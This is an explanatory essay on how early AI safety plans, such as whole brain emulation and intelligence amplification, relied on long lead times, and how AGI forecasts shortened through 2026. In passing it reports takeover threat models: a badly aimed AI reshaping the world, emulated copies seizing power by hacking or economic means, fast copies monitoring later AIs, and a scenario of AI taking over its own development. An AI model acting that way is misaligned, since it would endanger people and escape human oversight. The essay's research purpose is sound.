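# How early AI safety plans relied on decades of lead time, and what happened when forecasts shortened

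## What did people expect about the arrival of advanced AI, and how did that change?

Since about 2000, a small but growing number of researchers, writers and donors have worked on the possibility that artificial intelligence will match human intelligence and then far exceed it, with terrible results if its goals are wrong. This field is now called AI safety. Many of its early plans required long preparation. Some people wanted whole brain emulation (also called uploading) to come first, which means running a detailed software copy of a particular human brain. Others favored intelligence amplification, which means making humans more intelligent through embryo selection, gene editing, drugs or brain implants, so that these smarter people could then deal with AI. Others wanted to build a community of capable people before the problem became urgent, or to finish the theory behind "Friendly AI",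 an early name for a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for people. All of these plans would take years, and nobody knew how many years remained before advanced AI arrived.

Forecasts about advanced AI usually concern when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. A timeline is best given as a probability distribution over years, but forecasters often quote only the median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. They also disagree about what counts as arrival, so a forecast means little without its definition.

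Three organisations recur in this history. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which the university closed in 2024. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and became a major funder of work on AI risk.

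### How a plan depends on a date

Suppose a donor sets up a doctoral programme in AI safety in 2010. The students need six years to graduate and perhaps four more before their research is useful to anyone building AI. The programme's payoff time, the number of years before it does any good, is therefore ten years. Its lead time is the number of years from its start until someone needs the results. If AGI arrives in 2040, the lead time is thirty years and the programme has two decades in which to be useful. If AGI arrives in 2018, the lead time is eight years and the programme produces almost nothing useful in time.

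The donor does not know when AGI will arrive, so the chance that the programme helps at all is the probability that AGI comes after 2020. A donor who puts the chance of an earlier arrival at 10% can more or less ignore the problem, while one who puts it at 60% should probably fund something else, unless the programme would do an enormous amount of good if AI comes late. That exception depends on leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is.

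More money does not always make research produce useful results sooner, because some research steps must be done in order and adding people does not speed them up much. The alternative is to delay the arrival of advanced AI with a halt, which is an enforced stop or long pause in developing more powerful AI.

### The founders were in a hurry

The people who started the field expected advanced AI to arrive soon, even though plans like these depended on a long wait. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed creating a smarter-than-human intelligence by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote it, and it was also his proposal for founding the Singularity Institute.

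The 2010 date was part of a plan that he called an "interventionist timeline", a description of how to change the future rather than a prediction. For predictions he used a separate measure, "Current Rate No Singularity", which was the date a technology would arrive if the world carried on at its present pace and none of the other technologies on his list arrived first. On that measure, he put both AI and devices joining minds to computers at 2020, the first contributions from people whose brains had been modified in childhood at around 2030, and uploading at 2040. His even-odds date for molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule, was 2010 or earlier.

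Yudkowsky wanted to hurry AI because he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nothing intervened, and he thought only a superior intelligence could prevent this. He therefore wanted AI to arrive about ten years earlier than it otherwise would. He thought this was feasible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. He ruled out uploading, which he believed was thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to speed up. He also wrote that humanity could not be picky about what kind of superintelligence it got, a view that the later idea of Friendly AI reversed.

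The early stages of the plan were quite concrete, but the later ones were vague. Work would start on Flare, a new programming language, with a first public release in six months to a year. The project would also develop Aicore, an open-source framework for writing programs that could reason about a subject. Yudkowsky allowed two to three years before Aicore did something impressive and another year before businesses could use it, and he didn't expect many users for at least four years. By then he hoped for an AI gold rush, in which companies and volunteers would improve the software for their own reasons. Over six more years, the project would progress through programs that rewrote their own code to Elisson, a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent. He guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start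 the project.

After the Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note calling much of the document obsolete. He now thought that a private team might build the seed AI in three stages with fewer resources, and that the AI industry might be unnecessary.

Yudkowsky gave little support for this forecast. He described his dates as best guesses, did not explain where most of them came from, and called the development times "wild guesses". The forecast is still strong evidence of what a founder believed. His plan had a payoff time and a lead time of ten years each, and a technology other than AI set the deadline. Both 2005 and 2010 passed without a seed AI or a nanotechnological war.

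### Several decades becomes the usual answer

Once those years had passed, people who thought about the question mostly gave later dates. Some people had given long estimates before. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports in its overview of earlier polls that when Donald Michie polled the audience of a London lecture series in 1972, most said that something like human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more. At a 2009 conference on AGI, which probably attracted enthusiasts, most of the experts questioned expected human-level AI within the coming decades.

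In a larger poll in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of its arrival by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from a conference on AGI. He suspected that people outside AGI would be more cautious, and his own poll supported this, with medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

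*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. This threshold was higher than before, and Grace and colleagues noted that polls with a looser definition should produce earlier dates. Part of the gap between the earlier 2045 estimate and 2061 therefore comes from the change in definition. Respondents also disagreed widely. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to reach the threshold in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74.

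Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, made its case for taking up the subject in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. He chose the term so that a system could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities. He held the 10% figure with only moderate confidence, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He put little weight on the polls because he thought respondents were answering off the cuff. His view came mostly from long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about what technical obstacles remained.

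In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that a donor should treat a 10% chance of advanced AI within 20 years as urgent, because philanthropy often takes a very long time to pay off. His colleague Daniel Dewey later tied the forecast to the year 2036 in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, so that Open Philanthropy would not repeat "20 years" every year.

### The view that preparation was premature

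Many AI researchers thought even this was much too early. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared preventing evil AI to combating overpopulation on Mars. In a remark that Karnofsky quotes, he said that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". Walsh reports that Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25, and 25% chose "never".

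Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the old debate in her April 2025 essay *'Long' Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*. People with "short" timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive in as little as 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should begin at once because it could take decades. People with "long" timelines replied that there was no evidence such AI would arrive in the next 30 years or so. They wanted attention to go to the harms of much simpler systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner considers both positions perfectly sensible, given what each side assumed about timing.

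Karnofsky complained that he could find no systematic argument for a wait of centuries. That seems fair, but it only addresses the part of Ng's remark about the date. Ng also said that he did not know how to do useful work on the problem, and a person could agree with Karnofsky about 2036 and still say that. Before anyone knows how a machine will work, it is hard to tell which safety research will apply to it. Shorter forecasts don't resolve this worry, which bears directly on any plan to finish the theory first.

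### The dates move closer

Survey forecasts changed little for some years after 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a 2019 survey in which researchers gave a 50% likelihood of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, this time defined as machines able to do every or almost every task humans can do. A small panel who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. In a 2022 survey, researchers' 50% date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. The first report of the 2022 survey, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), gave 2059. Because the date had barely moved, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022.

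In the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), using the same definition of advanced AI as before. Together, the researchers gave a 50% chance of its arrival by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and a 10% chance by 2027.

These forecasts are not very trustworthy as absolute dates, because the answers depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents were asked when all occupations, rather than all tasks, would be automated, and they gave 2116, although the two questions sound nearly the same. Respondents who named a year for a given probability arrived at 17 years for machines that beat humans at every task, while those who named a probability for a given year arrived at 34. The shift toward shorter forecasts is more believable than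 the dates themselves, because Grace and colleagues had asked the same questions a year earlier, in 2022, and even the 34-year answer was shorter than that survey's combined figure.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, moved further. Its users expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord cites a chart in which the site's average expected wait for AGI falls from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

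Individual forecasters also revised their published reasoning. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated that transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050, based on a comparison of the computation needed to train an AI with that of biological brains. Two years later she moved her median to 2040. Matthew Barnett, who had offered bets against people with short timelines, shortened his own in *Updating my AI timelines* in December 2022. After seeing ChatGPT, he thought long chains of reasoning were less of a barrier for language models than he had believed. He also now expected regulation to delay progress by 3 to 10 years rather than 20. His new median for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30% was 2047. He added that AI could be general and dangerous well before then, so his forecast is not comparable with a forecast of 2047 for machines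 that outperform people at every task.

By 2025, the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines had changed. Toner remarks that in 2016 it took an 8,500-word post, written by Karnofsky, to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Ord, summarizing her essay, writes that a long timeline used to mean no sign of AGI for 30 years or more, and that many of its staunch defenders now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as short. Ord's example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Amodei, who was Karnofsky's adviser in 2016 and by 2025 headed the AI company Anthropic, had a much shorter timeline. He said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027.

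The shift was not universal. One reader replied to Toner that long timelines had become short among people she knew in technology circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts, in both directions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has published his forecasts more openly than almost anyone, so they can be followed from year to year. Around 2023, his median forecast for AI able to replace people in 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely was 2027. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during that year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when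 they began writing. By publication in April 2025, the authors' medians had moved somewhat later, though they still regarded 2027 as the single most likely year.

Forecasts then moved later again. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is AI good enough at writing software that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario had described. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to 75%.

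The trend reversed in April 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the automated coder up to the middle of 2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Kokotajlo's median forecasts don't convey how unsure he was. In Forethought's essay, Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median is 2030. Although Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines, he put a tenth of the probability after 2050.

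### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

In spring 2026, the median expert still expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the forecasters gave an 80% chance. The forecasts also use a strict definition of AGI, under which a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of the human.

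Ord's median estimate is 2038 for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He sees disagreement among well-informed people as a reason for everyone to hold a wide distribution over arrival dates and to use it in planning.

Recent progress has fit the earlier dates better. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, superforecasters once gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so that July. The experts polled in spring 2026 expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the poll closed, the testing organisation METR put an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI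 progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, by a little. However, 18 months is a short test, and forecasters who predict next year's benchmarks well may not predict the date of AGI well.

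On 10 November 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues returned to forecasting 2027, the year of their *AI 2027* scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They published in haste and say the modelling may contain errors,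 but think these are very unlikely to overturn the conclusion. Although the expert panel used a different threshold, its forecast gave anyone starting a plan more than twenty years of lead time, compared with about a year under this one.

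## Why did some want human brains copied into computers first?

Whole brain emulation appealed to people who doubted that anyone could design a safe mind, because it would let them copy an existing one. In the magazine *Extropy* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described how this might work. He compared it to moving a program onto a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, provided they know its language. Scientists would first learn how small parts of the brain, such as cells and synapses, respond to their inputs. They would then take one person's brain apart, record every part and connection, and run the resulting model on a computer. They would not need to know how the parts together produce thought. Hanson suspected that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever face, in which case brain copies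 would arrive first.

His essay was mostly about economics. An uploaded contract lawyer could copy herself whenever the copy would earn enough to find life worth living, so a few willing lawyers could fill the whole profession and push wages down to the lowest that any of them would accept. Fifteen years later, the Singularity Institute was considering a safety plan that relied on the same facts, that a computer can copy an emulation and that a faster computer can run it faster.

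### Four thousand years of thinking time

Yudkowsky ruled out uploading in 1999 because he thought it would take too long. In a 2009 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon argued that it deserved another look. The talk was based on joint work with Carl Shulman.

The talk started from the danger that a very capable AI designed from scratch would rearrange the world to suit its goals. Salamon thought that most changes on that scale would kill us. An emulation would instead start with the goals of the person it was copied from. The plan was for a careful developer to obtain emulations before anyone built AGI. Since emulations would behave more or less like people, the developer could prepare for them years ahead. The copies would then run at high speed and do the safety research that ordinary people had no time for. Eventually they would either build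 a safe AGI or somehow stop AGI research permanently.

Salamon's main example was an arms race. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. Suppose the leading AI developer has a similar lead, gets emulations first, and has enough computers to run them at a thousand times human speed. Its four years would then allow 4,000 years of thinking, or 400 at a hundred times human speed. A developer that stops to work on safety normally uses up its lead, but this one could spend a thousand subjective years on safety and lose only one year to its rivals. Emulation is also one of the few proposals that would speed up serial work, which is research whose steps must be done in order.

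Salamon's later abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, gave more detail. Developers could use existing knowledge of psychology to choose whom to scan and to design institutions that give the copies good reasons to behave. Fast copies could also monitor the less humanlike AIs that came after them. To copies running a thousand times faster than humans, eighteen months of hardware progress would feel like 1,500 years. They would have plenty of time to think but relatively little computing power for each hour of thought, so they would tend to look for a deep theory of AI rather than build systems by brute force.

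But the example treats all research as thinking. A four-year physical experiment would still take four years, and a training run would take as long as before unless the computer running it were also faster. The 4,000 years would help most with mathematical and theoretical work, which the Singularity Institute favored, and much less with safety research that depends on building and testing large AI systems.

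Salamon also reported that in an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the "vast majority" believed emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. She gave no numbers, and people who attend such a workshop are hardly a neutral sample, so the poll shows little beyond the idea's popularity in these circles. She was more cautious in her talk, where she was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first and concluded only that speeding it up was "at least worth investigating".

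### What had to exist first

An emulation needs powerful computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans, and enough computational neuroscience to turn the scans into a working model. Salamon referred her audience to a roadmap of the technical requirements by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*. Anders Sandberg was Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute.

Nobody knew how much detail a brain emulation would need. The connections between neurons and a simple model of each neuron might be enough, or it might also need the concentrations of chemicals inside the brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that only a simulation of individual molecules would work and that the project is therefore infeasible. Bostrom was more hopeful and thought incremental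 progress could deliver all three technologies by very roughly the middle of the century.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when brain emulation might arrive by simulating 100,000 possible futures. Each future had a randomly chosen level of detail, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for the price of computing, and a year within the next thirty when serious scanning work would begin. Scanning then took about ten years on average, while the time needed to interpret the scans varied much more. Emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Among the futures that produced an emulation, the median date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates ran from 2053 to 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040.

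Sandberg warned that the result mostly combined his own guesses. An earlier version, which used different data on computing prices, had a median of 2059. Hanson complained in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* about that version's assumption that these prices would soon stop falling. But even 2059 was later than the 2040 to 2050 that experts gave for human-level machines in Müller and Bostrom's poll, so the upload-first plan required someone to reverse the expected order of the two technologies. The same poll asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. According to the reading group's guide, 46% of respondents from AGI conferences included emulation, while none from the list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers did.

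Sandberg's model also raises a problem for the 4,000 years. In 56% of its futures, hardware is the last technology to arrive. The first emulation then costs between $1 million and $1 billion to run at human speed, so running it a thousand times faster would cost at least $1 billion. Very fast copies are likely only if computing power has built up while scanning or neuroscience lagged behind. But when neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may come suddenly, after society has seen no progress for a long time and stopped paying attention. That would leave little time to prepare institutions, and having time to prepare was another of the plan's supposed advantages.

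### Research that could bring the danger closer

Another difficulty, which Salamon herself pointed out, is that the same three inputs also speed up brain-like AI. A donor who pays for better brain imaging or neuroscience can't easily reserve the results for people who want faithful copies, because AI developers can read the same papers and borrow whatever features of the brain look useful.

Bostrom thought that AI loosely based on the brain would be the most dangerous kind. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) explains the argument. Such a system would be messier than one designed from scratch, so it would be harder to give it chosen values. It would also lack the compassion and other human values that come with a complete copy of a brain. Safety therefore falls as a design becomes more brainlike and rises again only when the copy is nearly complete.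 A research programme that starts from ordinary software and aims for emulation has to pass through the dangerous designs in between. Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap, concluded that it might be better to promote AI designed from scratch, even if emulation would be safer once it existed. This reason not to hurry emulation did not depend on how soon AGI would arrive.

Eth accepted the danger but thought donors could reduce it by choosing carefully which research to fund. Brain-inspired AI mainly needs a conceptual understanding of the brain. An emulation needs much more detail, especially about what happens inside living synapses, and Eth thought only nanoscale probes could supply it. Funding such probes should therefore help emulation more than it helps brain-inspired AI. Sandberg took a similar view at a 2019 workshop of the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation. According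 to Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Sandberg and the foundation's founder, Randal Koene, concluded that emulation research would not necessarily help AI much, because one can reproduce what neurons do without discovering the algorithms they carry out.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful*, a more recent essay, rejects this hope. Its author agrees that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that brain research advances in noisy, partial steps. Long before anyone can emulate a whole person, somebody will be able to emulate useful pieces, such as a single neuron modeled accurately over a long period. The author thinks solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be "quite bad", because AI companies would use the results, and a project large enough to finish the job could hardly keep them secret.

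One reader replied that this argument was right about projects to emulate a whole brain but too sweeping about maps of the brain's wiring. Such a map could help researchers find the cell groups behind human drives such as compassion, which matter for making AI safe, while adding little to what small laboratory studies already show about how the cortex learns. The essay's author conceded that the argument was not mainly about projects that only map wiring.

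The feared route to AI, reading an algorithm off a scanned brain, has not mattered so far. Language models reached their present abilities without it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. This rough estimate is compatible with the essay's warning, because an average project will probably achieve too little to speed anything up, but one that got halfway might be dangerous.

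### An unstable stage, open to abuse

Danger would remain even if emulation succeeded. Salamon reasoned that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Copies of a single person might also take over by economic means or by hacking, and competition between emulations might gradually erode human values. She listed four states that could last: human extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled one. Since the world without emulations is unstable too, she focused on whether emulation improved the odds of a good outcome, and thought it probably did.

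Bostrom later objected that copying brains first would add a risky transition without removing the one to AI designed from scratch. Such AI would eventually be more powerful than any copied brain, so people would have to survive its arrival either way. If it came first and went well, they would face only one great risk.

Eth replied that the two transitions are not equally dangerous, and that the difference is large. The world already contains billions of human-level minds, and none has taken it over. Brains tolerate small errors, and psychologists know something about recognizing antisocial people. The great risk is still the later arrival of AI designed from scratch, and Eth would rather have fast, intelligent and ethical emulations handle it. If they could not make that AI safe, slower biological humans would be even less likely to. This is a good argument as long as the people to be scanned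 are chosen for their ethics. But Eth admits that market forces might favor the most profitable workers instead, and that a highly competitive economy of emulations might race toward AGI with fewer safeguards.

Abuse of emulations is harder to separate from the plan, because some of the proposed safety measures are themselves disturbing. Salamon noted that an operator could save a copy at its most productive moment and restart it whenever its feelings changed, and that a "Big Brother" could use the same method to keep its goals from changing. She compared a tightly controlled society of emulations to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that guards could watch any inmate at any time. Hanson had already imagined in his *Extropy* essay that thieves might steal one copy of a person and torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves.

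Salamon accepted that moral objections might rule out such control, but said that emulations would still have advantages. They might take a longer view because they might never die, and they might take the next radical technological change more seriously after living through one. This argument is much weaker because it relies on a guess about how people would feel after uploading, rather than a method for keeping emulations predictable.

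### Faster and cheaper versions

Some of the doubts at the 2019 Carboncopies workshop were about emulation itself rather than its timing. Wiley reports that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and several organisations concerned with AI risk, questioned whether emulation could help humans keep up with AI. He said that little could have kept horses competitive with cars. He also worried that an emulation might gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineers would do better to design the AI themselves.

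Four years later, shorter AI forecasts revived interest in the plan, even though it seemed to need several decades. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) explains that people who now expected AGI sooner had become more worried about safety, and that some of them wondered whether a concerted effort could produce emulation much faster. The organisers set three conditions: AGI must not be extremely close, money and effort must be able to speed up emulation a lot, and the hurry must not create other dangers.

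Some of the thirty invited researchers were very optimistic. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. David Dalrymple of Oxford presented a plan for a world in which AGI was ten years away. The plan would use AI to fill in details that the scans missed. The organiser of a later dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, called the proposal "huge if true". But Lisa Thiergart, another speaker at the workshop, had already cut her forecast for dangerous AI from ten years to five. One group there proposed a brain model that included the non-neuronal cells and expected it to take fifty years to complete.

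The participants also proposed cheaper, "lo-fi" uploads. In one project, researchers would record video and audio of a mouse throughout its life and train a neural network to imitate its behavior, without first needing to understand how the brain works. They would then scan the mouse's brain wiring and check whether the model was equivalent to the living animal. The Foresight Institute puts the cost at about $10 million. The three projects that won the participants' vote received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

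At the next year's workshop, about sixty participants compared costs and dates. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes their figures as ballpark estimates. They estimated that a detailed human emulation would cost $2 billion to $4 billion and need about ten years of research, with about five to construct the first one. One risk they listed was that this might take longer than AGI. They estimated four years and $20 million for a lo-fi mouse, and seven years and $1 billion to $2 billion for a lo-fi human. But the group working on lo-fi emulation allowed up to twenty years for a comprehensive model of a human, so even the cheaper approach might not be ready before AGI.

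The cheaper version also gives up much of what made an upload trustworthy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows the 2008 roadmap in distinguishing an emulation, which reproduces a brain's behavior through the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to match the behavior. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary, which may imitate the writer convincingly but will probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary leaves out. A network trained on recordings of a person might fail in similar ways when it meets something new. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* similarly argues that when any project uses machine learning to fill gaps in its knowledge of the brain, the result becomes more capable without becoming more human. If imitating human behavior were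 enough for safety, there would be little need for uploads, since AI companies already train language models on an enormous record of that behavior.

### Where emulation stands now

Brain research has advanced a great deal since the roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of tracing a neuron's connections has fallen from about $16,500 in the first complete wiring map, of the worm *C. elegans*, to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Researchers have mapped several adult fruit fly brains and can record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once. But no method can record every electrical spike from even 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of large brains to become feasible long before anyone can record what all the cells in those brains are doing, and nobody yet knows how to work out a neuron's behavior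 from its structure alone. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

The worm shows how far a wiring map is from an emulation. Scientists have had its map for nearly four decades, yet according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* the most advanced model in 2026 reproduces only basic movements and cannot learn, because its connections never change. The safety plan depends on copies that can learn, since a copy that cannot form memories might behave plausibly for some seconds or minutes but could not do 4,000 years of research. To model learning, scientists would have to know how synapses change over hours and days. The methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so scientists can look at each synapse only once.

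Scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would also take about 190,000 years of microscope time and cost around $100 billion, according to the memo. A newer technique, which swells the tissue until its synapses are visible under ordinary microscopes, might reduce the cost to about $4 billion if engineers combined the best existing equipment.

Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, thinks in a comment quoted by the memo that if researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also describes the goal as likely a few decades away. The forecast date for human emulation has therefore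 moved at most about fifteen years earlier since Sandberg's estimate of 2064, while the most worried AI forecasters now expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027.

In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons writes that he began working on brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, by giving AI models something of human thought and behavior. He is now less certain that this will work, "given the velocity of AI development", and puts more weight on other benefits, such as new drugs and materials.

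The memo goes further and argues that emulation will almost certainly come after AGI, probably by a year or more even with superintelligent help, because laboratory neurons need months to mature and the method would have to be tested on mice. By then AI systems could do the fast research that Salamon wanted from emulations, and much more cheaply. One emulation would need about 20,000 advanced H100 AI chips, at roughly $40,000 an hour, and could run at most about five times faster than a person. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead gives 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000.

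The author also doubts the safety argument. Small changes in brain chemistry can alter a person's character, so a slightly inaccurate copy might be "effectively drunk or insane". Developers can also already inspect and test AI systems more thoroughly than they can any human. These objections would remain even if AGI were fifty years away. The author thinks early investment in emulation would be useful only if governments halted AI development long enough for it to catch up, and gives about a 1% chance that such a halt would happen and that emulations would be useful.

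## Why did some want more intelligent humans first?

Intelligence amplification, like emulation, was a possible way to get better minds for AI safety work, but it didn't require copying a brain. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) credits the idea to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, which listed it among several routes to superhuman intelligence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, suggested in 2004 that the Singularity Institute plan for amplification. In 2011 he set out the argument at length on the web forum LessWrong.

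### Clever enough to build it, too dull to make it safe

Wei Dai suspected that humanity was smart enough to build a superintelligence but not to make it safe. He thought humans were at best barely clever enough to build a dangerous one. Having a real chance of building a safe one, a Friendly AI, presumably takes more intelligence, because the task is harder and it would be a strange coincidence if both had the same minimum. His example was a world in which Friendly AI takes at least ten people with an IQ of 200. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if they follow a bell curve that far out, the expected number of such people alive today is about 0.1.

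Wei Dai also considered accidents. People of low ability can't build a dangerous AI even by mistake, and people of very high ability would probably notice what was wrong with their design. The risk of building one by accident therefore rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls. This implies that a small increase in intelligence could make an accident more likely, though he did not dwell on the point.

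He proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay all significant AI projects until those children had grown up and become researchers. He also mentioned drugs, brain surgery, and emulating minds and then improving them. He expected human values to keep at least some influence over the future even if amplification went wrong. He presented all this as intuition and asked for other people's intuitions, and nobody has measured either minimum since.

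### Muehlhauser's doubts

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, compared amplification with other strategies, including technical work on Friendly AI, strategy research, emulation, better political and scientific institutions, and a larger community of people who cared about the problem.

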